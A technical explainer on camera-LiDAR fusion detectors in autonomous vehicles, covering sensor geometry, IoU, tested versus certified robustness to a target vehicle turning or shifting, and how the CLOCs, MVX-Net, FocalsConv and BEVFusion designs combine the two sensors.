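# Camera-LiDAR fusion in autonomous vehicles: detecting a vehicle whose position, orientation or shape changes

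## How a camera and a LiDAR detect the vehicle ahead

An autonomous vehicle's perception system works out where the other road users are. Several times a second, it takes the latest sensor readings and produces a list of objects, each with a position, a size and a heading. A separate program, the planner, then chooses a path and a speed that keep the vehicle clear of everything on the list. The vehicle directly ahead is often the most important object, because the distance to it determines when to brake.

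Many perception systems use a camera and a LiDAR together to detect the vehicle ahead. The camera takes images. The LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and each scan returns a set of 3D points called a point cloud. A fusion detector uses the images and point clouds to output 3D boxes around objects. The vehicle that carries the sensors is the ego vehicle, and the one it has to detect is the target vehicle. When the target turns, moves away or has an unusual shape, the image and the point cloud both change, and the fusion detector can lose the target or put it in the wrong place.

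### What each sensor measures

In 2011, Geiger, Lenz and colleagues drove a station wagon around Karlsruhe to record KITTI, a public dataset that became a standard test for detectors. The car, described in *Vision meets Robotics*, carried four 1.4-megapixel cameras and one rotating laser scanner on the roof. The hardware has improved since then, and the cameras on the newest Waymo taxis have 17 megapixels (Waymo, 2026), but each type of sensor still measures what it did then.

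A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. The image is dense, with a value at every pixel, and shows brake lights, number plates and the outline of a distant car. A pixel's position in the image gives the direction the light came from, but not how far it travelled.

A LiDAR measures distance by sending out a short laser pulse, timing the echo and multiplying half the travel time by the speed of light. The echo from a car 20 m ahead returns after about 133 billionths of a second. The KITTI scanner has 64 beams, turns ten times a second and measures distance to within 2 cm, out to 120 m. An average scan holds about 120,000 points, each with three coordinates and a reflectance value, the strength of the echo.

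The LiDAR data contain no colour and have large gaps between points. The 64 beams span 26.8 degrees vertically. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring rows of points are about 37 cm apart at 50 m, so only about four rows cross the back of an ordinary car. A camera still captures a complete image of the car's rear at that distance.

### From a 3D point to a pixel

To use both sensors together, the software needs to know which pixel shows the same bit of bodywork as a given LiDAR point. Calibration provides the link: it is the measured position and orientation of each sensor relative to the others, together with the camera's lens parameters. Geiger and colleagues write the whole step as a product of three matrices:

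y = P · R · T · x

Here x is the LiDAR point, with a 1 appended to its three coordinates so that a single matrix can both rotate and move it. T, the rigid-body transformation, carries the point from the LiDAR's coordinate system into the camera's. It consists of a rotation matrix and a translation vector, and it also swaps the axes, since "forward" is x for the KITTI scanner and z for the camera. R, the rectifying rotation, turns the point into the common orientation to which the software has aligned the images of all four cameras. P, the projection matrix, contains the focal length f in pixels, the image centre (c_u, c_v) and the sideways offset b of the camera in question. Written out, with X, Y and Z for the point's position to the right of, below and in front of the reference camera, the pixel's column and row are

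u = f · (X − b) / Z + c_u  and  v = f · Y / Z + c_v.

In KITTI, the focal length can differ slightly between columns and rows. To obtain the matrix T, the researchers picked 50 matching points in the laser and camera data by hand and adjusted T until these points and a second measure of depth agreed as well as possible. They recalibrated after every day of recording. If T is slightly wrong, or if the two sensors record at different moments, LiDAR points land on the wrong pixels.

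A camera loses depth when it divides by Z. For the reference camera, where b is zero, with a focal length of 700 pixels, a point 0.9 m to the right and 20 m ahead lands 31.5 pixels right of the centre, as does a point 1.8 m to the right and 40 m ahead. Simonelli (2019), in *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection*, calls 3D detection from one image an ill-posed problem for this reason. Detectors have to make up for the missing depth with assumptions, for instance about how large cars are, which help but introduce their own error. A car 1.8 m wide at 20 m covers 63 pixels, as does a car 2 m wide at 22.2 m. At this range, a 20 cm error in the assumed width therefore shifts the estimated distance by more than 2 m.

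*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) compares detectors' scores on nuScenes, a public dataset with several cameras and a LiDAR. The usual measure is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. On the validation scenes, the best camera-only detector in the comparison scored 37.0, the best LiDAR-only detector 65.1, and the best fusion detector, which the paper itself introduces, 71.1. The gap between camera and LiDAR is somewhat exaggerated, because the camera-only detectors date from 2021 and 2022 and newer ones score higher. TransFusion, a detector that exists with and without camera input, gives a cleaner comparison. Adding images raised its score from 65.1 to 67.5. On ordinary scenes, most of the accuracy comes from the LiDAR, and the camera adds a few points.

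Gaining those points takes computing time. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) compared each detector's output with where the objects were when the computation finished, because objects can move in the meantime. On one graphics card, the fusion detector BEVFusion took 119 milliseconds and the LiDAR-only version of TransFusion took 80. BEVFusion scored 4.1 points higher on ordinary mAP but 4.4 points lower on the time-corrected score. With faster software on the same card, both took 20 milliseconds or less and BEVFusion led again on the time-corrected score, so its earlier deficit came from the implementation.

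### Which driverless fleets carry a LiDAR

The companies that run driverless taxis disagree on whether LiDAR is necessary. Waymo, the market leader in the United States, uses it. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four LiDARs and six radars (Waymo, 2024), and in February 2026 the company announced the start of fully autonomous operation with that system. The previous generation had 29 cameras and five LiDARs, according to Electrek, so Waymo has reduced the number of sensors but kept every type. Waymo argues that this mix provides redundancy, because LiDAR and radar keep the perception system working when rain, grime or ice limits what a camera sees. Amazon's Zoox also combines cameras with LiDAR and radar (Fortune, 2026).

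Tesla relies on cameras alone. Its *Cybercab Rider Guide* (4 September 2026) covers driverless rides in a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. Fortune describes the driving system as camera-only, and Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* puts the number of cameras at eight. Tesla started removing radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic parking sensors a year later, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Removes Ultrasonic Sensors From Autopilot* (2022). Tesla North's *Tesla AI Chief* (2026) quotes Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, as saying, "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem." He argues that the images already contain enough information and the software only has to extract it.

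The geometry above does not refute him, because overlapping cameras, the ego vehicle's motion and learned estimates of car size can all narrow down the depth that a single image leaves undetermined. It is still unclear how accurately they do so and how often they fail.

### The box, the confidence score and IoU

A 3D detector's output has much the same form whatever sensors it uses. *COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on mathematical guarantees for fusion detectors, represents each detection as a box, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score. The box takes seven numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for width, height and length, and one for yaw, the angle by which the vehicle has turned about its vertical axis. A car that pitches or rolls would need two more angles. KITTI's labels omit them on the assumption that they are close to zero,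 which is reasonable on flat roads.

The confidence score is the neural network's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely the box is to hold a vehicle. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that eight out of ten such boxes are correct. Engineers set a threshold and discard every box that scores below it. Huang and colleagues give 0.8 as the usual threshold for reporting a vehicle.

The standard measure of a predicted box's quality is intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the predicted and true boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

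Take a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, and suppose that the predicted box is perfect except that it sits a distance d too far forward or back. Width and height cancel out, and what remains is

IoU = (4.5 − d) / (4.5 + d).

This falls to 0.5 when d reaches 1.5 m. For a sideways error, the car's width of 1.8 m replaces its length of 4.5 m, and an error of 0.6 m is enough. The measure reaches the limit of 0.5 when the error is one third of the car's dimension in that direction, so it allows much larger errors along the road than across it.

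Huang and colleagues count a box as correct if its IoU is above 0.5. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* set a stricter threshold of 70% for cars, but for 2D boxes in the image. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation* also applies the overlap criterion to 3D boxes. At a threshold of 0.7, the box for the example car can be off by only 0.79 m lengthwise or 0.32 m sideways. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its IoU threshold.

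### A missed vehicle and a misplaced one

A detector can fail in two ways. It misses the target if no box on it scores above the confidence threshold, even if the network produced a well-placed box with a lower score, such as 0.6. It misplaces the target if it reports a box with the wrong position, size or yaw.

If a vehicle goes undetected, the planner treats the lane as empty and does not brake for it. A single miss usually does little harm, because at 50 km/h the ego vehicle covers only 1.4 m between scans of a LiDAR that turns ten times a second, and most systems track objects from one scan to the next. Several misses in a row are harmful.

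When a detector misplaces a vehicle, the direction of the error matters. If the box is too far away, the planner brakes too late. If it is too close, the ego vehicle tends to stop early. This is unpleasant and may surprise the driver behind, but it is less likely to cause a collision with the detected vehicle. Tanaka and colleagues tested this in simulation. They gave a planner the true positions of all objects, added one type of error at a time and scored the resulting drive, with higher scores for better driving. The table lists their scores beside the IoU that the same error would produce for the example car. The IoU values are calculated from the geometry and are not part of their experiment.

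| Error added to the boxes | Planner's score | IoU for a 4.5 m by 1.8 m car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.928 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 m too near (objects within 20 m) | 0.935 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 m too far (objects within 20 m) | 0.858 | 0.76 |
| Yaw wrong by 7.5° | 0.854 | 0.84 |
| Yaw wrong by 15° | 0.798 | 0.72 |
| Yaw wrong by 30° | 0.718 | 0.55 |
| Yaw wrong by 45° | 0.654 | 0.39 |

A box placed 0.6 m too near slightly improved the planner's score, and one placed 0.6 m too far clearly lowered it, although both have the same IoU. Beyond 20 m, the same displacement made little difference in either direction.

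The yaw results are more worrying for anyone who relies on IoU. A 30° error still passes the 0.5 limit, although it moves each corner of the example car by about 1.25 m and worsened the planner's score far more than the error in distance did. A detector could therefore miss a 30° turn of the target and still count as successful if it got everything else right. IoU clearly measures geometric agreement and is only a loose measure of safety. The exact scores should be read with caution, because they come from a single planner and the researchers applied the same error to every object, which real detectors do not do.

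### Tested robustness and proven robustness

A physical transformation is a change in the target's orientation, position or shape in the world. Papers on guarantees call it a "semantic transformation" to distinguish it from the artificial noise that earlier research added to individual pixels. Huang and colleagues study two: rotation, which turns the target about its vertical axis, and shift, which moves it along the road. In each case, a single number, the angle or the distance, determines how both the image and the point cloud change. Using two sensors is meant to keep detection working when one fails, but physical transformations make this difficult because they alter the input of both.

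Empirical robustness, one of two ways to state how well a detector copes with such changes, is its performance on the worst case that a search or an attack found. For rotations of up to 30° to either side, Huang and colleagues tested each scene in steps of 0.01°, about 6,000 orientations, and kept the worst result. This search is thorough, but it covers only individual orientations, and the detector may perform worse at one in between.

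Certified robustness is a proven lower bound on performance for every transformation in a stated range, under stated assumptions. The proof also covers the orientations between the steps. In Huang and colleagues' method, the bound holds with 95% confidence because part of the calculation uses random samples.

The true minimum confidence score lies between the lower bound guaranteed by a proof and the lowest score found by a search. Suppose a search over all rotations up to 10° finds a lowest score of 0.86, and a proof for the same detector guarantees at least 0.81. The true minimum is then between 0.81 and 0.86, so the vehicle's score stays above the threshold of 0.8 throughout. If the proof guaranteed only 0.40, the minimum could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.86, and we would not know whether the detector fails.

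The guarantee for one scene and one range is called a certificate. It is a mathematical theorem about one detector's output. In the car industry, certification often means official permission, and a regulator's approval is a legal decision about a vehicle or a service, including its brakes, software and operator. Neither the theorem nor the approval implies the other. Waymo counts seven years of driverless service up to February 2026, but Huang and colleagues present their 2025 method as the first to give fusion detectors any such guarantee, so earlier approvals were not based on a certificate of this kind.

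## What each sensor records when the vehicle ahead turns or moves

A car that turns or brakes moves as one solid body, so a short formula gives the new position of every point on it. The image and the point cloud change in a more complicated way, because each sensor records only the surfaces in its line of sight, and the car exposes some surfaces and hides others as it turns or moves.

### Formulas for turning and shifting a vehicle

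The axes are those of the camera: X points right, Y down and Z forward. Suppose the target turns on the spot by an angle r, clockwise as seen from above, about a vertical line through its centre at (X_c, Z_c). A point (X, Y, Z) on its bodywork moves to

X′ = X_c + (X − X_c) · cos r + (Z − Z_c) · sin r

Y′ = Y

Z′ = Z_c − (X − X_c) · sin r + (Z − Z_c) · cos r.

A shift by δ metres along the road is simpler:

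X′ = X,  Y′ = Y,  Z′ = Z + δ.

In the paper by Huang and colleagues, x points left, which reverses the signs of the two sine terms.

For the camera, the projection formula turns each new position into a new pixel, provided that nothing blocks the view. The LiDAR needs a rule for which point a beam hits. As Hu, Ziglar and colleagues (2019), in *What You See is What You Get*, describe it, a return marks the place where the free space along a beam ends. For a beam in direction ω, the measured distance is therefore

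ρ(ω) = the smallest t > 0 for which t · ω lies on the background or on the moved vehicle,

and the recorded point is ρ(ω) · ω. Everything behind that point stays hidden, which is why Hu and colleagues call a LiDAR scan "2.5D".

Huang and colleagues write the combined change as two functions of the same angle or distance, one for the image and one for the point cloud. These functions have no closed-form expression, even though the car's motion can be written in only three lines. To find what the sensors would record at a given angle, the researchers place the car at that angle in CARLA, a driving simulator, and generate a new image and point cloud.

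A single parameter can describe the car in both inputs only if both sensors record it at the same moment. In the KITTI recordings, the scanner triggered the cameras each time it faced forward. The scanner turned ten times a second, so its beams took about 5 milliseconds to sweep across a car that filled 18° of the view. Even if the gap to the car closes at 10 m/s, it shrinks by only 5 cm in that time. One angle and one distance therefore describe both inputs well for a vehicle directly ahead.

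### Moving the car from 10 m to 15 m

The figures below are calculated, not measured. They assume a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, directly ahead and facing away, whose rear is a flat rectangle that reaches down to the road. The camera has a focal length of 720 pixels and sits 1.65 m above the road. The LiDAR sits 1.73 m above the road, and its beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically. The sensor heights are those of the KITTI car.

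| | Rear face at 10 m | Rear face at 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| Width in the image | 130 pixels | 86 pixels |
| Height in the image | 108 pixels | 72 pixels |
| Lower edge, below the horizon | 119 pixels | 79 pixels |
| LiDAR columns across the face | 51 | 34 |
| LiDAR rows on the face | 21 | 14 |
| LiDAR returns from the face | about 1,090 | about 490 |

The vehicle's rear shrinks by a third in both width and height in the image, so it covers 44% of its former area. The number of LiDAR returns falls to about 45% for the same reason, and the spacing between columns of points grows from 3.5 cm to 5.2 cm.

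Besides the car's width in pixels, the position of its lower edge in the image also indicates the new distance, if the road is flat and the camera's height is known. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) names apparent size and vertical position as the clues that a depth-estimating network most likely uses. Its tests included pasting a cropped car into an image as if it stood 1.5 times as far away, the same ratio as here. With both clues present, the network estimated the distance successfully. A real shift changes both clues together, but a careless edit can change only one.

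The assumed LiDAR is close to KITTI's 64-beam scanner, for which *CAE-LO* (2020) gives angular steps of 0.18° horizontally and about 0.43° vertically. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a recording car with newer LiDARs, whose steps range from 0.1° by 0.125° to 0.18° by 1.3°. If these spacings held across the whole rear face, the same car at 10 m would produce about 7,000 returns with the finest sensor and about 370 with the coarsest.

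The spacing between beams often varies within one sensor. *Training a Fast Object Detector for LiDAR Range Images Using Labeled Data* (2019) reports that KITTI's scanner has steps of about a third of a degree near the horizon and coarser ones below. In *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026), Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues counted the returns from a real car as it drove away from a parked one at walking pace. Their LiDAR packs 104 of its 128 beams into a band from 3.8° above the horizontal to 6.5° below it. The curve of returns against distance bends at 13 m, within the 10 m to 15 m range that Huang and colleagues chose for their shifts. The bend is probably due to this dense band. If the sensor sits about 1.7 m up, the band's lower edge meets the road some 15 m ahead, so at closer range the lower part of the car falls among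 the sparser beams. A simulated LiDAR with evenly spaced beams did not reproduce the bend.

The target's material and shape also affect how many points the LiDAR records. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) shows two cars side by side on a rainy day, a white one with a normal number of points and a black one with almost none. The count of 1,090 is an upper estimate because it assumes that every beam that hits the car produces a return. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) reports that, in measurements with a 128-beam roadside LiDAR, SUVs yielded more points than ordinary cars, especially at medium and long range, because they are taller and expose more surface.

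### Turning the car by 30°

Now leave the car where it was, with its centre 12.25 m ahead and its rear face at 10 m, and turn it 30° clockwise. It is 4.5 m long. Seen from far behind, the width of its outline grows from 1.8 m to

4.5 · sin 30° + 1.8 · cos 30° = 2.25 + 1.56 ≈ 3.8 m.

The rear face now makes up 1.56 m of this width, and the previously hidden right side makes up 2.25 m. At close range, perspective makes the far end of the car look smaller, so the outline in the image grows proportionally somewhat less than this width, from 130 to about 227 pixels. The side takes up 125 of those pixels.

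If the car is again treated as a simple box, the turn reduces the LiDAR returns from the rear face from about 1,090 to about 830 but adds about 920 from the side, so the total rises by more than half. A turn can thus give the detector more data about the target, whereas moving the car away always reduces the amount.

The points on the side are less evenly spaced. A rotating LiDAR takes its samples at equal angles, so their density on a surface depends on where the sensor is, as *Characterizing Perspective Error in Voxel-Based Lidar Scan Matching* (2024) shows for a wall. On the turned car, neighbouring columns of points are about 6.5 cm apart at the rear of the side and 13 cm apart at the front.

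Their distances are less certain too. A laser beam has a width, and on a slanted surface one edge of the beam travels further than the other. *FAST-LIVO2* (2024), a system that tracks a robot's motion with LiDAR and camera, gives the resulting uncertainty as

δd = d · [cos φ / cos(θ + φ) − cos φ / cos(θ − φ)],

where d is the distance, φ the angle between the beam and the surface's perpendicular, and θ the angle by which the beam spreads to either side. *SurfFill* (2025) puts the full spread of one common scanner at 0.17° in its wider direction. At 10 m, the formula then gives zero for a surface that faces the sensor, 1.7 cm at 30° and 5.1 cm at 60°. After the turn, the beams meet the rear face at roughly 30° and the side at about 60°. The error on the side is small compared with the size of a car, but it exceeds the 2 cm accuracy that Geiger and colleagues quote for their scanner.

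### Why editing a stored recording is not enough

Rotating or shrinking a stored camera image of a car does not correctly show the car after it turns or moves. Rotating the image turns it about the camera's viewing direction, so the car appears to tip over sideways. If the car moves 5 m farther away, shrinking it to two thirds of its size in the image is correct for the rear face. But the front end moves from 14.5 m to 19.5 m and should shrink only to 74%.

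The formulas also fail when applied to a stored point cloud. If the software adds 5 m to the Z coordinate of each stored point, it places 1,090 points at a distance where the sensor would record 490. If it turns the stored points by 30°, it produces a rear face with too many points and no side. *Simulated LiDAR Repositioning* (2021), which generates scans from new viewpoints out of old ones, acknowledges that a tree scanned from the front still has only its front when the viewpoint moves behind it. Moving a car closer leaves too few points, because more beams would hit it than the stored scan has points for. *Paved2Paradise* (2023) needs a special procedure to fill in the missing points.

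The visible part of the background also changes. With its rear face at 10 m, the car hides a strip 7.2 m wide on a wall 40 m away. Moving it to 15 m narrows the strip to 4.8 m, and turning it by 30° at the original distance widens it to 12.6 m. A pedestrian near the wall can therefore appear or disappear even though only the car has moved. In sunlight, the car's panels become brighter or darker and its shadow changes shape, which affects the image but not the geometry of the point cloud.

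The camera and the LiDAR sit in different places, so the regions hidden from each are different. *Pixel-level Extrinsic Self Calibration of High Resolution LiDAR and Camera* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that when software projects LiDAR points into the image, some parts of the background that the camera recorded receive no points, while points from behind the foreground object land on top of it. These areas move with the vehicle ahead.

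*LiDAR-EDIT* (Ho, Thach and Zhu, 2024) shows how much work it takes to move a car convincingly within a recorded scan. The software removes the car and uses a neural network to fill in the background it had hidden. A second network completes the car's unseen sides. The software then places the car on the ground at the new position, resamples it in the LiDAR's beam pattern and deletes whatever it now hides. The result looks realistic, but the filled-in parts are plausible guesses.

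Much cruder edits are useful for training a detector. Hu and colleagues found that copying rare objects such as buses from one scan into another improved a detector's accuracy on these classes by 9.1 percentage points on average, even though some copies ended up behind walls. The copies kept their original position relative to the sensor, so at least their point pattern was roughly right. A guarantee for a particular scene has stricter requirements, because it concerns the inputs the sensors would actually produce.

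### The jump at the outline

As the car turns, LiDAR points in the middle of a face move smoothly, but points at the car's outline can jump. For example, a beam might only just hit the rear left corner of the turned car, 10.9 m from the LiDAR. If the car turns back by 0.01°, the corner moves by 0.4 mm and the beam misses it. If the beam then hits a building 40 m from the LiDAR, the return jumps by 29 m.

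The distance would jump even without a building. On an empty, flat road, a beam that had hit the corner 1 m above the ground would continue to the road surface about 26 m from the sensor, 15 m farther than before. An upward beam passing beside a tall truck may hit nothing and produce no return. *EdgeRegNet* (2025), a method for aligning images with point clouds, marks the edge of an object wherever the distance changes by more than a tenth between neighbouring returns. That threshold would be 1.1 m here, well below the 15 m jump.

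A single small step rarely causes such a jump. As seen from the sensor, one degree of turn moves this corner sideways by about 2 cm, and neighbouring columns of beams are 3.8 cm apart at that distance. Only about one in 190 steps of 0.01° therefore makes a column switch between car and background at this corner. When a column does switch, up to 20 returns can jump at once, because the assumed sensor stacks its beams in vertical columns and the example car has a perfectly vertical edge. The curved bodywork of a real car would spread the jumps over slightly different angles.

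A real beam also has a width, so at the car's outline, part of the pulse can hit the car and the rest the background. According to SurfFill, the laser spot of the scanner mentioned above measures 40 by 25 mm at 10 m. Yuan and colleagues describe two consequences. If the car reflects strongly, its echo dominates even when the centre of the beam has already passed the edge, and the car appears slightly too wide in the scan. If the background is close behind the car, the two echoes merge and produce false points in between, called bleeding points, which blur the transition. When the background is many metres behind the car, the echoes arrive separately and the sensor reports one or the other, so the jump in measured distance remains.

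A camera pixel on the car's outline mixes light from the car and the background in proportion to the area each covers, so its value changes gradually as the edge crosses it, without the jumps that occur in the LiDAR data. In this example, one degree of turn moves the outline by about 1.4 pixels. The pixel's brightness stays within a fixed range however far away the background is. A certificate needs a limit on how much the inputs change between neighbouring angles, and the jumps make that limit much harder to justify for the LiDAR than for the camera.

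### Overturned trucks, open doors and other changes

Unlike rotation and shift, many changes to a vehicle take more than a single number to describe.

| Change to the target | What describes it |
|---|---|
| Turning about the vertical axis | One angle |
| Moving along the road | One distance |
| Tipping over, or lifting one end | Roll and pitch angles, and the new height of the centre |
| Opening a door or tailgate | The angle at the hinge |
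| Bending at a coupling (trailer, towed car) | A separate heading for each part |
| Carrying a load that sticks out | The load's size, shape and position |
| Crash damage | No short list of numbers |

The effects of these changes follow from the same geometry. The examples again use made-up but realistic dimensions.

A truck 12 m long and 2.5 m wide, lying on its side across the road 30 m away, would return more than 1,300 points to the assumed LiDAR, more than the car did from 10 m. These points form a long, low wall, and the image shows a roof, or an underside with axles. The difficulty is therefore recognising the object as a vehicle. The output format is also a problem because yaw is its only angle, which keeps every box upright. An upright box can still enclose a truck on its side with its height and width swapped, but it cannot fit tightly around a car leaning at 20° in a ditch.

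An open door changes the outline on one side only. A door 1.1 m long, opened to 70°, reaches about 1 m into the neighbouring lane. A box that fits the example car's body exactly but leaves out the door has an IoU of 0.64 with a box that includes it, which passes the 0.5 threshold. A load that sticks out behind is even easier to miss. At 8.5 m, a beam 10 cm thick that extends 1.5 m beyond the rear bumper returns only about six points, compared with 1,090 from the rear face behind it. A box that leaves out the beam still has an IoU of 0.75, but its nearest surface is 1.5 m too far away. Tanaka and colleagues' planner did noticeably worse when nearby boxes were only 0.6 m too far away.

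A single box has only one heading, so when an articulated truck bends by 30° at the coupling, a box aligned with the cab is 30° wrong for the trailer. Tanaka and colleagues calculate that a yaw error of this size reduces the IoU to 0.27 for a large vehicle and to 0.55 for their shorter example car. When a car is towed on a rope, the detector may report two vehicles with a gap between them that looks passable. If a tow truck lifts one end of the car, the car's pitch changes as well.

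Huang and colleagues argue that their method extends to any transformation that a fixed set of parameters fully determines. This would include a door swinging on its hinge or a trailer changing its angle, although each additional parameter multiplies the number of positions to check. Crash damage is harder to parameterize because metal can crumple in countless ways. An engineer could define a family of dents in a simulator and vary their depth and position, but the guarantee would then cover only those dents.

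## How fusion designs combine the two sensors, and how errors pass through

Fusion detectors differ mainly in the stage at which they combine the image and the point cloud. Some run a complete detector on each sensor's data and compare the resulting boxes, while others combine the data before predicting any boxes. This choice determines which sensor places the box, which sets the confidence score, and whether the system can use the camera to detect a vehicle that the LiDAR branch missed.

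### CLOCs: comparing finished boxes

*CLOCs* (Pang, Morris and Radha, 2020) combines the sensors as late as possible, using the outputs of two existing detectors that it leaves unchanged. One detector draws 2D boxes on the camera image, and the other produces 3D boxes from the point cloud. A detector normally finishes with non-maximum suppression, which deletes any box that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one. CLOCs collects the boxes before this step and keeps even those with very low scores. SECOND, one of the LiDAR detectors in the experiments, supplies 70,400 boxes per scan.

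The software then projects each LiDAR candidate into the image and compares it with the 2D boxes. For 2D box i and LiDAR candidate j, a small neural network f receives four numbers:

T_ij = (image IoU of i and j, score of i, score of j, distance of j).

The new score of candidate j is the highest value of f(T_ij) over all 2D boxes that overlap it. If no 2D box overlaps the candidate, the method keeps it and sets both the image IoU and the 2D score to −1.

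The network returns one new score per LiDAR candidate and no new boxes, so CLOCs cannot output a box that its LiDAR branch never proposed. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that late fusion "prunes rather than creates new detections", and *CLOCs-R* (Beuck, Nguyen and Dhakal, 2026), a proposal to add radar to the design, names this as the main limitation of CLOCs. It is less severe in practice because SECOND makes two predictions at each of 200 × 176 grid positions, so some candidate almost always lies near the car. The camera can help recover a missed car if one of these boxes fits well but scored too low, but not if all of them have the wrong position or yaw.

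The camera's 2D box can help check the yaw of a LiDAR candidate. Suppose the example car, with its rear face at 10 m, is turned by 30° and the 2D box fits it perfectly. A candidate with the correct yaw matches the box. The calculated image IoU is 0.56 for a candidate that still faces straight ahead, because it is much too narrow, and 0.78 for one turned 30° the wrong way, because the car's outline is similar whichever way it turns.

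The check is weaker for a shift. With the rear face at 15 m, a candidate placed 1.5 m too far away has a 3D IoU of 0.5 but an image IoU of 0.82. The camera can therefore raise the score of a box that is dangerously misplaced along the road. The camera also indirectly affects the final geometry, because non-maximum suppression runs after the re-scoring and keeps the highest-scoring of several overlapping LiDAR boxes.

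On KITTI's test set, adding the camera raised SECOND's average precision for cars of moderate difficulty from 72.55 to 78.45. For PV-RCNN, a stronger LiDAR detector, it rose only from 80.28 to 80.67. Pang and colleagues also removed one input of the fusion network at a time. On the validation set, average precision fell from 82.73 with all inputs to 80.96 without the 2D score, 38.64 without the LiDAR score, and 78.95 without the image IoU, which is slightly worse than SECOND on its own.

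### MVX-Net: attaching image features to LiDAR points

*MVX-Net* (Sindagi, Zhou and Tuzel, 2019) merges the data much earlier. A neural network first extracts image features, numbers that describe what each region shows. In the PointFusion version, the software projects every LiDAR point into the image, looks up the 512 features at that location, compresses them to 16 and appends them to the point's own data. It then groups the points into voxels, blocks of space measuring 20 by 20 cm and 40 cm high. A single 3D network processes the voxels and outputs the bounding boxes and their scores.

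The second version, VoxelFusion, attaches the image features to each voxel that contains at least one point, instead of to individual points. Sindagi and colleagues mention that one could extend it to empty voxels.

When the example car turns, its newly visible side adds LiDAR points, each with image features attached. Moving the car from 10 m to 15 m removes points along with their image features. This loss should affect VoxelFusion little at first, because nearly all the voxels on the rear face still contain several points. The gaps between the assumed LiDAR's points become larger than the voxels only beyond about 57 m. In a real recording reported by Beuck and colleagues, a car at 14 m received about 2,000 points and a car at 63 m received 39.

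MVX-Net attaches image features to LiDAR points, so it cannot use them for a vehicle without any points, however clearly the camera shows it. A black car in the rain can return almost no points. The camera can help when a car has only a few points, and because the image features enter before the 3D network, they influence the box as well as the score. Misleading image features, or a small calibration error that attaches them to the wrong points, can therefore also move the box.

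On KITTI's validation set, average precision for cars of moderate difficulty rose from 65.7 for the LiDAR-only version to 73.3 with PointFusion and 72.2 with VoxelFusion. When the boxes were compared only from above, which ignores height and vertical position, PointFusion's gain shrank to 1.2 points, from 83.7 to 84.9. The images therefore probably improved mainly the estimates of height and vertical position. They seem to have done much less for position on the road and yaw, which change when a vehicle shifts or rotates.

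### FocalsConv: deciding where the 3D network looks

In a network that processes voxels, each layer updates a voxel from its neighbours. Most of the space around a vehicle is empty. The usual layers either spread every occupied voxel into all its neighbours, which takes a lot of computation and blurs the objects, or spread none, which leaves gaps between separate groups of points.

*Focal Sparse Convolutional Networks for 3D Object Detection* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that predicts which occupied voxels should spread into neighbouring positions. For each occupied voxel, it predicts 27 importance values, one for every position in the surrounding 3 × 3 × 3 block. If the centre value is at least 0.5, the voxel spreads into those neighbours whose values are also at least 0.5. The fusion version adds image features to the LiDAR features before predicting these values,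 then adds image features again to the voxels predicted to be important.

Image features can help fill gaps in the LiDAR data on a car that has moved away, or along the side of one that has turned. New voxels appear only next to occupied ones, so the LiDAR still determines where the 3D network can detect a vehicle. The network then computes the box and the score from the combined features, as in MVX-Net.

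The threshold makes the detector's response less smooth. If an importance value rises from 0.49 to 0.51 as the target turns, a voxel appears all at once. These jumps add to those already in the LiDAR data at the car's outline.

Chen and colleagues report that adding camera images barely changed detection scores for cars. On KITTI's test set, the car score rose from 82.12 to 82.28. On nuScenes, images raised the average over ten classes from 63.8 to 67.8, but the score for cars fell slightly, from 86.7 to 86.5, and trucks gained only 1.2 points. Most of the improvement came from small objects such as bicycles, whose score rose from 36.3 to 52.5. An average over all classes can therefore overstate how much the camera helps detect cars and trucks.

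### BEVFusion: a shared map from above

The designs so far use the image only where the LiDAR has already found something. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) argue in *BEVFusion* that this wastes most of the image. With a 32-beam LiDAR, fewer than 5% of the image features coincide with a LiDAR point, and detectors that attach features to points discard the rest.

BEVFusion instead converts both inputs into bird's-eye-view maps, which show the scene from above. It flattens the LiDAR voxel features vertically. The camera branch must first estimate depth, so it assigns each image feature a probability for each of 118 distances, spaced half a metre apart between 1 m and 60 m. It then places a copy of the feature at every distance along the line of sight, weighted by the probability, and adds up the copies that fall in the same grid square, which might measure 40 by 40 cm. Six cameras produce about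 two million of these copies per frame.

The network stacks the two maps and runs further layers over them. One output gives the likely centres of objects, and others give their size and rotation. Both sensors therefore affect the box and the score, and the camera can add evidence for a vehicle in a square that contains no LiDAR points.

A shift in the car's position is harder for the camera branch than for the LiDAR branch. LiDAR measures the new distance, so its points move to the right squares, but the camera features do so only if the network estimates that distance correctly. A 2 m error puts them five squares away from the car's LiDAR features. Liu and colleagues include extra layers to compensate for local misalignment and acknowledge that more accurate depth might improve the results. When the car turns, the network has to reconcile the car's new outline in the LiDAR map with a changed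 and somewhat smeared outline in the camera map.

A test of each sensor's contribution compared three versions trained on a shortened schedule. The camera-only version scored 33.3 mAP, the LiDAR-only version 57.6 and the fusion version 66.4.

### Newer designs: queries and routing

Many current detectors use object queries. Each query is a list of numbers that represents one possible object and has a reference point in 3D space. The detector updates the query with information from the sensor features, then converts it into a box and a score. TransFusion, for example, first proposes vehicles from the LiDAR data and then refines these proposals with image features, so it shares some of CLOCs' dependence on the LiDAR.

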